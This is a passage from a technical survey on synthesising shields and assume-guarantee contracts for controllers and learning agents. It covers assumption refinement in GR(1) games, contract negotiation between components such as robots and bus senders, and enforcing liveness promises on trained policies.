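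Controller 1 doesn't rely on controller 2 until the fourth row, where the reliance becomes mutual. There, controller 2 promises to send one unit of power to the battery whenever generator 1 is degraded, and none otherwise. With that promise, two generators that each supply 4 units normally and 3 when degraded are enough. When reliance is mutual, Ozay and colleagues require the mutual promises to be safety properties that satisfy the one-step-longer condition, but they allow goals in one direction, and here only controller 1 promises a goal. The power transfer doesn't create a loop within a single step, because it depends only on the state of generator 1, which both controllers can see.

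The central controller needs one unit less in total, partly because it can send power both ways. This would be difficult with two controllers, because both would have to decide on the transfer at the same time. However, the central controller takes much more computation to synthesize.

In this example, the aircraft descends infinitely often because controller 1 follows a fixed strategy. A learning agent under a winning-region shield might never descend, even though it always could. Controller 2 could still keep the cabin pressure within its limit, but the cabin might never reach its nominal temperature.

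Ozay and colleagues chose the interface formulas by hand and leave automating this step to future work.

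## How are missing assumptions found when no shield exists?

Even after an engineer writes down every assumption they can think of, the synthesis algorithm can return an empty winning region, which means no shield exists. Often the specification gives the environment too much freedom. Minepump's specification does this if it lacks the assumption that high water and methane never occur together. Several algorithms can search for the missing assumption.

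Most methods for finding missing assumptions start from a counterstrategy, an environment strategy that defeats every system strategy. If the system can't win a GR(1) game from the starting state, the environment can, so a counterstrategy always exists for an unrealizable specification. The counterstrategy is a finite-state machine that reads the system's outputs and picks the next inputs.

### Requests that someone can cancel

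Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, give a small example, which they simplified from a hardware specification that was particularly hard to analyze. The environment controls the signals "request" and "cancel", and the system controls "grant". There are two guarantees:

- After every request, grant is on at some later step.
- If cancel or grant is on, grant is off in the next step.

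The environment can defeat any system by sending a request and keeping cancel on forever. Grant then has to stay off, and the request never gets an answer.

Counterstrategy-guided refinement repairs such specifications in a loop:

1. Check whether the specification is realizable. If it is, stop.
2. If not, compute a counterstrategy.
3. Find a formula that is true when the environment follows the counterstrategy, and negate it. The negation is a candidate assumption.
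4. Add the candidate to the assumptions and go back to step 1.

In the example, the counterstrategy satisfies "from some point on, cancel is always on". The negation of this property is GF ¬cancel, or "cancel is off infinitely often". Adding the negation as an assumption makes the specification realizable, because the system can wait for a step in which cancel and grant are both off and then grant in the next step. The loop therefore stops after one round.

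Other formulas would also have excluded this counterstrategy. Chatterjee and colleagues compare several assumptions, including these five:

| Assumption | Enough? | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| cancel is always off | yes | the environment can never cancel anything |
| cancel is off infinitely often | yes | applies even if there are no requests |
| for every request, cancel is off at the same step or later | no | |
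| for every request, cancel is off at some later step | yes | applies even after the system has granted the request |
| for every request, at some later step cancel is off or grant is on | yes | |

The third and fourth assumptions differ by a single step. In this example, the system sets grant before it reads the inputs of the same step. Suppose a request arrives at step 0 while cancel is off, which is enough to satisfy the third assumption. If the system doesn't grant at step 1, the environment turns cancel on permanently and the request stays unanswered. If the system does grant at step 1, the environment sends a second request at that step with cancel still off, then keeps cancel on from step 2. Grant must be off at step 2 because it was on at step 1, and it must stay off after that because of cancel, so the second request is never answered.

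### When one round is not enough

*Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications* (Alur, Moarref and Topcu, 2013) uses a longer version of the example, in which the system has a second output, "valid". Valid must be off whenever cancel is on, and grant and valid must be on together infinitely often.

The first counterstrategy keeps both request and cancel on at all times. The candidate assumption "request is off infinitely often" excludes it but isn't enough, because the environment can vary its requests and still keep cancel on, as the next counterstrategy does.

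Cavezza, Alrajeh and György (2019) point out in *Minimal Assumptions Refinement for GR(1) Specifications* that the assumption "cancel is off infinitely often" isn't enough here either. For a valid grant, cancel must be off both in the step before, so that grant can be on, and in the step itself, so that valid can be on. The environment can prevent this by turning cancel on every other step. In the next round, the loop adds the assumption "if valid is off, cancel is off in the next step", which makes the specification realizable.

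The newer assumption would have been enough on its own. Whenever cancel is on, valid must be off, so cancel has to be off in the next step. Cancel is therefore off infinitely often, which makes the older assumption redundant. A loop that only adds assumptions can't detect this redundancy. Cavezza and colleagues record which counterstrategies each assumption excludes, and they drop an assumption once the others exclude all of its counterstrategies. Dropping redundant assumptions makes the result easier to read and speeds up the search, since the time to compute a counterstrategy grows linearly with the number of assumptions.

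### Three sources of candidates

The number of logically different candidates can be doubly exponential in the number of variables, so every method considers only certain kinds of formula.

Li, Dworkin and Seshia (2011) use templates. As Alur and colleagues describe the method, the user writes formulas with placeholders, which the program fills with variables until it finds a formula that the counterstrategy satisfies. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of variables the user includes, and most of the resulting formulas don't hold on all runs of the counterstrategy.

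Alur and colleagues derive the formulas from the counterstrategy. They first ignore the signals and treat the counterstrategy as a graph. In the example with the valid signal, the second counterstrategy has four states, and the run leaves the first and cycles through the other three forever. Graph algorithms find statements that hold on every run, such as "the run eventually stays in the last three states" or "the run eventually visits the third state". The program then replaces the states with the inputs the environment chooses there. Cancel is on in all four states and request is off only in the third, so the first statement becomes "cancel eventually stays on". Its negation is again "cancel is off infinitely often".

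The user must still choose which variables may appear. With both variables, the second statement leads to the candidate "cancel is never on while request is off", while using cancel alone leads to the simpler but stricter "cancel is never on". The method finds the weakest candidates for the chosen variables and type of formula, but combining them can have effects that are easy to miss. For example, one solution combines "cancel and request are never on together" with "cancel is never on while request is off". Either one alone still lets the environment cancel, but together they forbid it. Alur and colleagues warn that such a result may not be what the designer intended. The search also stops at a depth that the user sets, so it can miss solutions.

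Cavezza and Alrajeh (2016), in *Interpolation-Based GR(1) Assumptions Refinement*, use a theorem-proving technique called Craig interpolation to choose the variables. They take a single run of the counterstrategy and write one formula that describes the run and the assumptions, and another that describes the guarantees. The two formulas contradict each other because the run violates a guarantee. When two formulas contradict each other, there is always a third, called a Craig interpolant, that follows from the first, contradicts the second and uses only variables that occur in both. The interpolant gives a reason why the run fails, and they derive the candidate assumptions from its negation.

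They test this on a lift with three floors. It has to visit every floor infinitely often but may move only while someone is pressing a button. The environment wins by never pressing any. The interpolant is "all three buttons are off", and the method derives three candidates from it:

- Some button is on at the start.
- If no button is on, some button is on in the next step.
- Infinitely often, some button is on.

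All three make the specification realizable, but the first does so only because it contradicts an existing assumption that all buttons are initially off. No environment can satisfy both, so any system meets the specification.

In a larger test, Cavezza and Alrajeh removed a known assumption, that a "ready" signal is on infinitely often, from the specification of an on-chip communication bus. They tested versions with two, four and eight devices competing for the bus, and the method found related assumptions each time. For two devices, one of them was that ready is on at least every second step. The older methods could produce candidate assumptions about other signals if the user picked the wrong variables. Those candidates excluded the first counterstrategy but didn't make any more of the guarantees achievable.

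Interpolation tends to give weaker assumptions than patterns do, because a candidate assumption has to exclude only one run of the counterstrategy, not all of them. Excluding one run is enough because a counterstrategy must satisfy the assumptions however the system plays. The loop always terminates, although the bound on the number of rounds is doubly exponential in the number of variables. It can also end with the useless assumption "false" if an interpolant isn't in a form that translates into GR(1).

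### Restricting the edges of the game

Chatterjee and colleagues look for assumptions on the game graph instead of guessing formulas. Each state belongs to the system or the environment, and its owner chooses which outgoing edge to follow. An assumption restricts the environment's edges.

The first step uses the cooperative winning region, which contains the states from which the play can satisfy the specification if both players help. The environment must never take an edge out of this region, because the specification can't be satisfied afterward even if both players cooperate. These edges are the smallest set to forbid that makes the safety part of the specification achievable without ruling out any play that satisfies it. An algorithm can compute this set in polynomial time. Forbidding fewer edges is sometimes enough, but it can distort the problem. In one example, forbidding a single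 edge makes the specification realizable, but only for a system that keeps its output off forever.

The second step deals with liveness by making some of the remaining edges fair. If the play visits the start of a fair edge infinitely often, the environment must take that edge infinitely often. Finding the smallest sufficient set of fair edges is NP-hard, even if the goal is just to visit certain states infinitely often. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore look for a locally minimal set, from which no edge can be removed. They start with all the environment's edges in the set and try removing them one at a time, keeping an edge only if the system would lose without it. For each check, they replace the environment's fair choices with random ones, because if a random choice is made infinitely often, every option is taken infinitely often with probability 1.

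There may be no unique weakest assumption. Suppose the system must keep its output on until signal A arrives, or off until signal B arrives. Assuming "A eventually arrives" is enough, because the system can keep its output on. Assuming "B eventually arrives" is also enough, because it can keep its output off. "A or B eventually arrives" is weaker than both but is not enough, because the system has to choose its output before it is clear which signal will come.

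For the original request-cancel example, the method's assumption is an automaton that Chatterjee and colleagues could not express in temporal logic. Alur and colleagues criticize the approach for this, because engineers have to understand an assumption before they can judge it.

### Adequately permissive assumptions

In *Computing Adequately Permissive Assumptions for Synthesis*, Anand, Mallik and colleagues (2023) drop the goal of finding the smallest set of restrictions. They want assumptions that other components can use as requirements, and set three conditions. Let Φ be the specification and Ψ the assumption.

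- Ψ is sufficient if, from every state in the cooperative winning region, the system has a strategy that achieves Φ against every environment strategy that keeps Ψ.
- Ψ is implementable if, from every state, the environment has a strategy that keeps Ψ whatever the system does.
- Ψ is permissive if every play that satisfies Φ also satisfies Ψ.

An assumption that meets all three is adequately permissive. The request-cancel example with the valid signal shows that the conditions are independent:

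| Assumption | Sufficient | Implementable | Permissive |
|---|---|---|---|
| cancel is off infinitely often | no | yes | yes |
| grant is on infinitely often | yes | no | yes |
| cancel is always off | yes | yes | no |
| infinitely often, cancel is off for two steps in a row | yes | yes | yes |

The first assumption fails because the environment can alternate between setting and clearing cancel. The second concerns a signal that the system controls, so the system can violate the assumption by never granting anything. No environment strategy can therefore guarantee the assumption, and it is sufficient only vacuously. The third excludes plays in which the environment sometimes cancels but the system still gets its valid grants.

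The fourth assumption is adequately permissive if the system reads each step's inputs before it sets its outputs, as in the GR(1) games of Bloem and colleagues. The system can then wait for the second quiet step and issue a valid grant. Every valid grant after the first step requires two quiet steps, so the assumption excludes nothing useful. But a GR(1) goal can't refer to the next step, so the refinement loop can find this assumption only if someone adds a variable that stores the previous value of cancel.

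Permissiveness matters when the environment is another agent with its own goal. In an example from Anand, Mallik and colleagues, the first player wants the play to eventually stay within two states, v₁ and v₂, and the second wants it to eventually stay in v₁. The first player could assume that if the play is in v₁ infinitely often, the second player takes a certain edge out of v₁ infinitely often. This assumption is sufficient and implementable, but it would prevent the second player from reaching its own goal. The permissive alternative is to assume that the second player eventually stops using a different edge. If the first player makes a similar promise, both can reach their goals.

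If the goal is to visit a set U infinitely often, the construction works outward from U:

1. Compute the cooperative winning region and forbid the environment's edges that leave it.
2. Start with the set U.
3. Add every state from which the system can reach the current set without help.
4. Add every remaining environment state that can force or choose a move into the current set in one step. The edges from these states into the set form a live group. If the play visits their starting states infinitely often, it must take at least one edge of the group infinitely often.
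5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there is nothing left to add.

Step 3 keeps the assumption permissive because it requires nothing of the environment where the system can manage alone. Live groups also keep it permissive. If either of two edges leads to U, a live group requires the environment to use only one of them, whereas two separate fair edges would force it to use both. In the original request-cancel example, one such condition is enough: if requests are waiting infinitely often, then cancel is off infinitely often while a request is waiting. When there are no requests, the environment can cancel without restriction.

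For goals of the form "eventually stay in U forever", the construction instead lists edges that the environment may take only finitely often. Parity games, which can express every temporal-logic specification, need a combination of all these restrictions. Computing these restrictions takes O(n⁴) time for n states. This is consistent with the NP-hardness result because the construction doesn't minimize the number of restrictions.

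Anand, Mallik and colleagues compared their tool, SImPA, with their reimplementation of GIST, an earlier tool that uses forbidden and fair edges. On 230 parity games from a synthesis competition, SImPA took 65 seconds on average and always finished within the one-hour limit. GIST averaged 1,079 seconds, timed out on 59 games and found no sufficient assumption for another 20. This is partly because some goals require the assumption that the environment uses certain edges only finitely often, which GIST can't express.

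### Why finished components are easier

In ordinary verification, algorithms can learn an assumption from a finished component. Cobleigh, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu (2003) did this with L*, an algorithm that learns an unknown finite automaton by asking questions about it. Suppose components C₁ and C₂ both exist and should together satisfy a safety property P. The method looks for an assumption A under which C₁ satisfies P and which C₂ keeps:

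1. The learner asks whether C₁ satisfies P when its environment behaves in a particular way. A program simulates C₁ to find out.
2. From the answers, the learner builds a candidate A.
3. A model checker tests ⟨A⟩ C₁ ⟨P⟩. If this fails, A allows too much, and the learner receives the failing run.
4. The model checker then tests ⟨true⟩ C₂ ⟨A⟩. If this holds, the proof is complete. If not, C₂ can behave in a way that A excludes. Either this behaviour makes C₁ violate P, so the system has a real error, or A was too strict and the learner tries again.

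This works because each question in step 1 has a definite answer. The behaviours under which C₁ satisfies P make up the unique weakest assumption. For finite components and safety properties, this assumption is an automaton that L* can learn.

In synthesis there is no C₁ to simulate. Whether an environment behaviour is harmful depends on a strategy that nobody has chosen yet, so the example with signals A and B has no unique weakest assumption. Once the system's strategy is fixed to keep its output on, the unique weakest assumption is that A eventually arrives or B is there from the start.

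A shield lies somewhere between the two cases. Once it exists, an engineer could treat it as a finished component that may take any allowed action and try to learn a weaker assumption under which it is still safe, but this doesn't help an engineer who has no shield yet.

### Can anyone keep the assumption?

Cavezza and colleagues want assumptions to be weak, so that the system works in as many environments as possible, and concise, so that engineers can check them. An assumption can have both properties and still be implausible. The algorithms treat all inputs alike, so the assumptions they produce can restrict the wind just as they can restrict another robot. For the lift, two of the three candidate assumptions require people to keep pressing buttons forever, which nobody can promise in an office building at night. It would probably be better to drop the guarantee that the lift visits every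 floor even when nobody calls it, but a loop that only adds assumptions can't make that repair. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) points out that if the environment violates the assumption, a system synthesized this way gives no guarantees.

If another agent controls the inputs, a shield on that agent could enforce the assumption. For example, a shield that sees the valid signal can enforce the earlier assumption "if valid is off, cancel is off in the next step". But the system could then keep valid off indefinitely, which would prevent the other agent from cancelling anything. This would be unacceptable if cancel were an emergency stop.

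A shield can't enforce the liveness property "cancel is off infinitely often". It could enforce the safety property "cancel is never on for more than ten steps in a row", which implies the weaker assumption. The weakest assumption therefore isn't always the best one for shields. However, the limit of ten is arbitrary, and the stricter rule excludes some plays that satisfy the weaker assumption.

Plain safety specifications don't have this problem, since the construction of Anand, Mallik and colleagues then only forbids edges. But the construction assumes that players take turns. At the junction, if agent 1 moves first, it gives the assumption "if agent 1 picks 1, agent 2 picks 0". This is adequately permissive in the turn-based game, where agent 2 sees agent 1's choice. If both choose simultaneously, agent 2 can guarantee that it satisfies the assumption only by always picking 0. The game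 also treats all other agents as a single player. A single player can easily satisfy an assumption such as "at most one of the other robots is in the corridor", but separate robots would first have to divide it among themselves.

The other agent also has its own task. In the factory example of Anand and colleagues, the robot that must keep leaving the cell where the raw material is kept also has to collect material there. To do both, it may in turn need to assume something about the other robot.

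## How can components negotiate a contract?

When two agents each have a task, any assumption one makes about the other becomes a demand on the other, which may need its own assumptions to meet that demand. A contract must make these demands compatible. The simplest approach is to let each agent assume only that the other will achieve its own task.

### Assuming that the partner does its own job

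*Assume-Guarantee Synthesis* (Chatterjee and Henzinger, 2007) applies this idea to a classic operating systems problem in which two processes share a resource that only one may use at a time. A process that wants the resource raises a flag and sets a shared variable, "turn", to the other process's number. It then waits for some condition to hold, uses the resource and lowers its flag. Afterwards it may ask again or stop asking. A scheduler decides which process runs next and must let both run infinitely often.

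Each process has its own specification, Φ₁ or Φ₂. Both specifications forbid the processes from using the resource at the same time, and each requires that its own process eventually gets the resource after asking for it. The programs lack only a few choices, mainly the waiting condition, which the algorithm has to pick from eight candidates. Chatterjee and Henzinger compare three ways to state the problem:

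| Version | Requirement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| cooperative | the two chosen programs together achieve Φ₁ and Φ₂ | a solution that depends on the partner's habits |
| adversarial | each program achieves its own specification whatever the other process does | no solution |
| assume-guarantee | each program achieves its own specification against any partner that achieves the partner's, and together they achieve both | Peterson's protocol |

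The cooperative version accepts programs in which each process waits until the other gives it the turn. These programs work as long as both processes keep asking for the resource. If process 2 asks once and then stops, process 1 will eventually wait forever.

The adversarial version is too strict because a hostile process 2 can start using the resource while process 1 is using it. Process 1 can prevent this only by never using the resource, which violates its own specification.

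In the assume-guarantee version, process 1 can ignore that attack because it would also violate Φ₂. But process 1 still needs protection against a partner that gets the resource itself and keeps process 1 waiting. Only one of the eight conditions provides this protection, by making process 1 wait while process 2's flag is up and it is process 2's turn. With the matching condition for process 2, this is Peterson's protocol, a textbook algorithm. If process 2 stops requesting the resource, its flag is down and process 1 can go ahead. If process 2 requests the resource again, it gives process 1 the turn. Process 2 can block process 1 only by raising its flag and never using the resource, which also violates process 2's own specification.

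The programs must together achieve both specifications, because "Φ₂ implies Φ₁" and "Φ₁ implies Φ₂" are also both true when both specifications fail. This requirement also means that replacing one program requires checking the pair again. In game theory, such a pair is a secure equilibrium, in which each player cares first about its own goal and second about making the other fail, and neither can do better by changing its strategy alone. To find one, the algorithm discards the states from which one process can secure its own goal and, with the scheduler's help, make the other fail. It then solves the cooperative game on the remaining states.

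### Trading safety promises

A partner's own task may not constrain it enough. For example, a robot with no task can block a corridor forever without failing at anything. In *Assume-Guarantee Distributed Synthesis*, Majumdar, Mallik and colleagues (2020) therefore search for additional promises.

In their introductory example, two senders share a bus, and each has four time steps to send one packet. If both write in the same step, the bus rejects both packets. The senders act simultaneously, and each can see whether the other is writing but not its internal state. Assuming that the partner will eventually send its packet isn't enough, because the two could keep writing in the same steps or keep waiting for each other. The negotiation then goes as follows:

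1. Sender 0 can't meet its deadline against an arbitrary partner. It would be able to if sender 1 never wrote after step 2, so this becomes sender 0's assumption and sender 1's guarantee.
2. Sender 1 now has to send its packet by step 2. It needs sender 0 to stay off the bus in step 2, so this becomes sender 1's assumption and sender 0's guarantee.
3. Sender 0 can stay off the bus in step 2 and send its packet afterwards. Both senders can now meet their specifications and their guarantees, so the negotiation ends.

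These contracts contain only safety properties, and each system's strategy must satisfy the one-step-longer condition, which means the system may break its guarantee only after its partner has broken the assumption. The usual induction over time then shows that both guarantees hold. Each system can later switch, without coordinating with its partner, to another strategy that meets its contract, which the pairs of Chatterjee and Henzinger don't allow.

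The procedure is sound, but it can miss solutions or run forever. Some of this is unavoidable because no algorithm can always decide whether suitable controllers exist when each system observes only part of the state.

Another reason is the restriction to safety. The algorithm starts from the forbidden and fair edges of Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, but each time the play reaches a state with fair edges, the partner must take the next one in a fixed order. If there is only one, the partner must take it every time. A robot that only had to leave a cell now and then may therefore have to leave it at every opportunity, which may prevent it from finishing its work there.

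The procedure also never revisits a choice. Several sets of fair edges may be sufficient, and each can be turned into different rotations. If the chosen option leads to a dead end, the negotiation fails even though another might have worked. Each round has only finitely many options, so the algorithm could backtrack and try another, but Majumdar, Mallik and colleagues leave this to future work.

The tool *Agnes* supports two systems, each with a safety specification or a goal of visiting certain states infinitely often. For one pair of senders with 255 and 67 states, the negotiation took 19 seconds. A shortcut that recognizes forbidden behaviour from the last few steps alone reduced this to 0.3 seconds and produced much smaller contracts. In a second case study, where one system fills a queue and the other empties it, the tool found no contract for three of the eight configurations.

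### Guarantees that don't depend on the partner

Anand and colleagues allow liveness properties in contracts. They assume that the players take turns and see the whole state, which makes a complete method possible.

Call the players 0 and 1. Player i has a goal Φᵢ, an assumption Aᵢ and a guarantee Gᵢ. The contract is independently realizable from a state if

- G₀ implies A₁, and G₁ implies A₀, and
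- from that state, each player i has a strategy that ensures Gᵢ ∧ (Aᵢ → Φᵢ), whatever the other player does.

Under the usual condition, Aᵢ → (Gᵢ ∧ Φᵢ), a player may drop its guarantee when its assumption fails, so two players can wait for each other forever. Here each player must keep its guarantee even if its partner does nothing to help.

If each player separately picks any strategy that meets its own condition, the two strategies together achieve both goals. The resulting play satisfies both conditions, so G₀ and G₁ hold. Since G₁ implies A₀ and G₀ implies A₁, both assumptions also hold. Both goals then follow from A₀ → Φ₀ and A₁ → Φ₁. The proof doesn't use induction over time, so it works for liveness as well as safety.

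Anand and colleagues also require that the contract be maximally cooperative. It must allow every play that achieves both goals, and it must work from every state from which the players could achieve both goals by cooperating. Without this requirement, a contract could meet the other conditions by prescribing one complete pair of strategies, leaving the players nothing to choose.

### Templates instead of strategies

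Anand and colleagues find such contracts using strategy templates, which describe many strategies by restricting the edges of the game graph. Anand, Mallik and colleagues build their adequately permissive assumptions from the same restrictions. The player must never take an unsafe edge and may take a co-live edge only finitely often. If the play keeps returning to the start of a live group, the player must keep taking edges from that group. A conditional live group applies only if the play also keeps visiting certain other states.

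To negotiate, each player computes an assumption template for its partner's edges and a strategy template for its own. Any strategy that follows the strategy template achieves the player's goal, as long as its partner follows the assumption template.

In the factory example, two robots move on a grid with columns A to C and rows 1 to 3. Robot 1 has to keep carrying raw material from B3 to a machine at A1. Ordinary synthesis would give it one fixed route. On an otherwise empty floor, a template only requires it to keep making progress. From A1 it must eventually go to A2 or B1, then to A3 or B2, and then to B3, with similar conditions for the way back. If something temporarily blocks one cell, the robot can take another route or wait.

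When the players exchange assumption templates, each has to follow two templates on its own edges, its own strategy template and the one that its partner needs. The templates are free of conflict if

- every state where the player moves has an outgoing edge that is neither unsafe nor co-live, and
- every state where a live group starts has such an edge within that group.

This check takes linear time. If it succeeds, the player can follow both templates by deleting all unsafe and co-live edges and alternating between the remaining ones in each state, though there are usually many other strategies that follow both. The contract consists of the two assumption templates, each one player's assumption and the other's guarantee. It is independently realizable because each player can follow its guarantee just by choosing its own edges.

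### The negotiation loop

The loop has four steps:

1. Each player computes its two templates for its own goal. The computation also gives a set W of states from which the players can achieve this goal by cooperating, and a set C of states that must be visited only finitely often.
2. The players exchange assumption templates and check for conflicts.
3. If there are none, they stop.
4. Otherwise, both add the same two conditions to their goals and return to step 1. The play must stay in the states that belong to both players' W, and it must visit the states in either player's C only finitely often.

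For example, player 0 may need player 1 to take an edge into state d infinitely often, while player 1's own goal allows that edge only finitely often. No strategy can do both, so in the next round both players add "eventually avoid d" to their goals and compute new templates.

In the factory, robot 2 collects material at B3 and delivers it to a conveyor belt at C1. Its goal is to keep visiting both cells if robot 1 keeps visiting the machine. Robot 1's assumption template requires robot 2 to keep leaving B3. Robot 2 has to combine this with its own goal, which requires robot 1 to let it into B3. In the final templates, robot 1 goes to A1 while robot 2 is at B3, and enters B3 only when robot 2 has made room. The templates also require robot 2 to keep making room and robot 1 to keep letting it back in.

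If robot 2 only had to meet its own goal, it could do so by keeping robot 1 away from the machine, because the "if" part of that goal would then be false. The contract prevents this by requiring robot 2 to guarantee the cooperation robot 1 needs, whether or not it helps robot 2 meet its own goal.

Anand and colleagues prove that the loop always terminates. After each failed round, either there are fewer states from which both players can still succeed, or fewer of these states may be visited infinitely often. With n states, there are at most about n² rounds. Computing the templates takes O(n⁴) time per round, so the total is O(n⁶). For a single goal of visiting certain states infinitely often, computing the templates takes time linear in the number of edges.

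The method is sound because the final templates form an independently realizable contract. It is also complete, meaning that if the players can achieve both goals from some state, the final templates contain strategies that do so. This is because the conditions added in step 4 hold on every play that achieves both goals, so no round discards a joint solution.

The players choose their strategies separately and never exchange their full specifications. But the negotiation uses the joint game graph, which contains every combination of the robots' positions. For two robots, that means 81 combinations on a 3 by 3 grid and 10,000 on a 10 by 10 grid. So despite its O(n⁶) bound, the negotiation is still subject to the exponential growth that limits central shields.

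### CoSMo and Agnes

Anand and colleagues implemented the loop in a tool called CoSMo and compared it with Agnes on mazes with walls and one-way corridors. The two robots must each keep returning to a different corner without ever colliding. Agnes crashed on many instances, which the comparison leaves out. For the other 120, the reported percentages correspond to these counts:

| | CoSMo | Agnes |
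|---|---|---|
| found a solution | 118 | 60 |
| reported that there is none | 2 | 44 |
| did not finish within 300 seconds | 0 | 16 |

When Agnes found a solution, it was typically faster than CoSMo. CoSMo's method is complete, so the two instances it rejected have no solution. Anand and colleagues therefore count most of Agnes's rejections as errors. However, some of the difference may arise because the tools solve different problems. Agnes looks for controllers that observe only their own state and the partner's outputs, and such controllers may not exist even when controllers that observe everything do.

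Templates also help when goals change. If a player gets a new goal, CoSMo computes templates for that goal alone and adds them to the old ones. The players renegotiate only if there is a conflict. Anand and colleagues compared this with genZiel, which solves one central game for all the goals together. CoSMo was clearly faster when five or six goals stayed in place while temporary ones were added and removed. But when goals only accumulated, genZiel often did better because it could quickly detect that no solution was left.

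### When both choose at once

Shielded agents usually choose their actions at the same time, so turn-based templates can't be applied to them directly. At the junction, templates could allow all three safe outcomes if the agents took turns, but not if both choose at once.

When players choose simultaneously, a player may also have to act randomly to achieve a liveness goal. *Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates* (Anand, Baier and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two robots that move clockwise or anticlockwise around a small grid. One robot has to enter a green area alone. If it follows a fixed rule, the other robot can always make the move that prevents this. If it picks its direction at random, each attempt has some chance of success, so it eventually succeeds with probability 1.

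The paper extends strategy templates to such games. A safety template lists the unsafe actions in each state, and it is the most permissive template that keeps the player safe against every opponent, just like an ordinary shield. The other types restrict probabilities. Let pₜ be the probability that the player gives to a certain set of actions on its t-th visit to a state:

- A live group requires p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … = ∞ for actions that make progress.
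- A co-live restriction requires p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … < ∞ for actions that the player may take only finitely often.

This is slightly simplified, because a live group can cover several states and contains a set of actions for each possible move by the opponent. The probabilities have to sum to infinity because a positive probability at every visit isn't enough. If the robot picks the necessary direction with probability 1/4, then 1/8, then 1/16 and so on, the sum is 1/2, so there is at least a 50 percent chance that it never picks that direction. A constant probability of 1/100 at every visit would be enough.

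A shield that only removes actions can enforce the safety template but not the live groups, because it can't stop a learning agent from gradually giving up an action the agent needs for progress.

Within these limits, the player can adjust its probabilities while it acts. In a simulation with 10,000 runs per setting, the robot generally needed about three steps to enter the green area alone when it chose both directions equally often. It was noticeably faster when it watched the other robot and gradually shifted towards the more successful direction.

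Anand, Baier and colleagues also tested how often templates for different goals conflict. When they added one random goal of visiting certain states infinitely often to an existing goal of the same type, at most 36 percent of the samples had a conflict. Goals of eventually staying within a set of states caused more conflicts. A common strategy may exist even when templates conflict, so combining templates can miss solutions here too.

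This extension computes one player's strategies against a hostile opponent and doesn't yet include contracts, assumption templates or a negotiation loop. At the junction, the safety template would allow each agent only to wait, as a shield without assumptions would.

### More agents and less information

None of these methods fully fits a team of shielded learners:

| Method | Moves | Each player sees | Liveness in contracts |
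|---|---|---|---|
| Majumdar, Mallik and colleagues | simultaneous | its own state and its partner's outputs | no |
| Anand and colleagues | in turn | the whole state | yes |
| Anand, Baier and colleagues | simultaneous | the whole state | no contracts yet |

All three are also limited to two players. Majumdar, Mallik and colleagues outline an extension in which the systems take turns negotiating with all their neighbours. Each system proposes a joint assumption about its neighbours, which the algorithm must project onto each neighbour's outputs. This projection is difficult for the same reason as in the two-bit junction. An ordinary projection of "at most one neighbour is in the corridor" would let all the neighbours in at once.

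Other methods cover more agents under different restrictions. *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for systems with full information* describes an algorithm for multiple agents that have full information and GR(1) goals. Its contracts restrict only the agents' infinite behaviour and leave the rest of the design to a later stage. In *A contract negotiation scheme for safety verification of interconnected systems*, Tan, Papachristodoulou and Dimarogonas (2023) prove the safety of physical systems described by nonlinear equations. They use barrier functions, which certify that a system can't leave a safe set. Finding a barrier function for a large system takes a lot of computation, so they split the problem into smaller ones and let the subsystems negotiate contracts. Dewes and Dimitrova propose contracts for agents with individual tasks and a shared safety constraint, using a temporal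 logic that measures how well a run meets a requirement.

Full observation may be easier to relax. Anand and colleagues note that players can follow their templates under partial observation if they can still learn what they need about their partner, but they don't treat this case formally. In the factory, robot 1 mainly needs to know whether B3 is free, not where else robot 2 might be.

Mainhardt and Schmuck, in *Synthesis of Distributed and Decentralised Supervisory Control via Contract Negotiation*, build this kind of restriction into the contract. They synthesize supervisors, which, like shields, disable certain events and leave the rest to the system. The contract between two subsystems uses only the events they share, so each can keep its other events private.

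## Can an agent that is still learning keep its side of a contract?

A learning agent starts out acting more or less at random, and its behaviour keeps changing until training ends. Whether it can keep a promise in the meantime depends on the kind of promise. Suppose two robots share a corridor with a doorway that fits only one of them. Agent 1 likes to stop in the doorway, and agent 2 needs to get through. Agent 1 could make any of these promises:

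| Kind | Agent 1's promise | What can keep it |
|---|---|---|
| safety | "I never stay in the doorway for more than ten steps in a row" | a mask, from the first training step |
| liveness | "I will leave the doorway again and again" | a shield that pushes harder the longer agent 1 stays |
| statistical | "I leave within ten steps at least 99 percent of the time" | only the policy that the figure describes |

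For the safety promise, the shield adds a step counter to the state and removes "stay" from the mask after the tenth step. The mask doesn't depend on the policy, so the promise holds even if the policy is random, half-trained or bad. The contracts of Adalat and colleagues contain only promises of this kind, so they protect the agents during and after training. The mask has to stay on after training, though, because an agent that always acted under it may never have learned to avoid the blocked actions.

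A statistical promise is based on measurements of one policy, so the measured figure can change if the agent trains further or the other agent behaves differently. Cascading learning avoids the second problem by freezing each policy before the next agent trains.

### Why the doorway looks fine during training

Suppose agent 1 earns a reward of 1 for every step it spends in the doorway and nothing elsewhere. In each step it can stay or step aside, and its safety mask allows both. To explore during training, it picks one of the two actions at random with probability 10 percent, and otherwise takes the action that currently looks best.

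Whatever agent 1 has learned, it steps aside with probability at least 5 percent at each step. The chance that it is still in the doorway after 100 steps is below 0.6 percent and tends to zero as the number of steps grows. The same holds each time it comes back. So with probability one, it keeps its liveness promise for as long as it explores this way. Agent 2 gets through regularly and learns a route that uses the doorway.

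When training ends, the engineers switch off exploration. Agent 1 has correctly learned that staying earns more, so it stays forever, and agent 2 waits forever. Agent 1 has violated its guarantee without taking an action its mask forbids. A GR(1) winning-region shield wouldn't have prevented this, since it only ensures that agent 1 could still leave.

Gradually reducing exploration doesn't necessarily help. As with the robot that had to enter the green area alone, the probabilities of making the right move must sum to infinity, and they don't if exploration falls too quickly.

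Keeping a little randomness after training would technically satisfy the promise. If agent 1 has a one-in-a-million chance of moving aside at each step, it moves aside infinitely often with probability one, but agent 2 waits a million steps on average.

### Pushing a trained policy towards its promise

Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, present a shield that makes a trained policy keep liveness promises. It works on policies that give each action a probability, and it uses a strategy template to decide which probabilities to change. In each step, the shield does the following:

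1. It sets the probability of every unsafe action to zero.
2. For an action that the agent may take only finitely often, it subtracts γ times the number of times the agent has taken it.
3. For an action in a live group, it adds γ times the number of visits to the group's starting states since the agent last took an action from the group.
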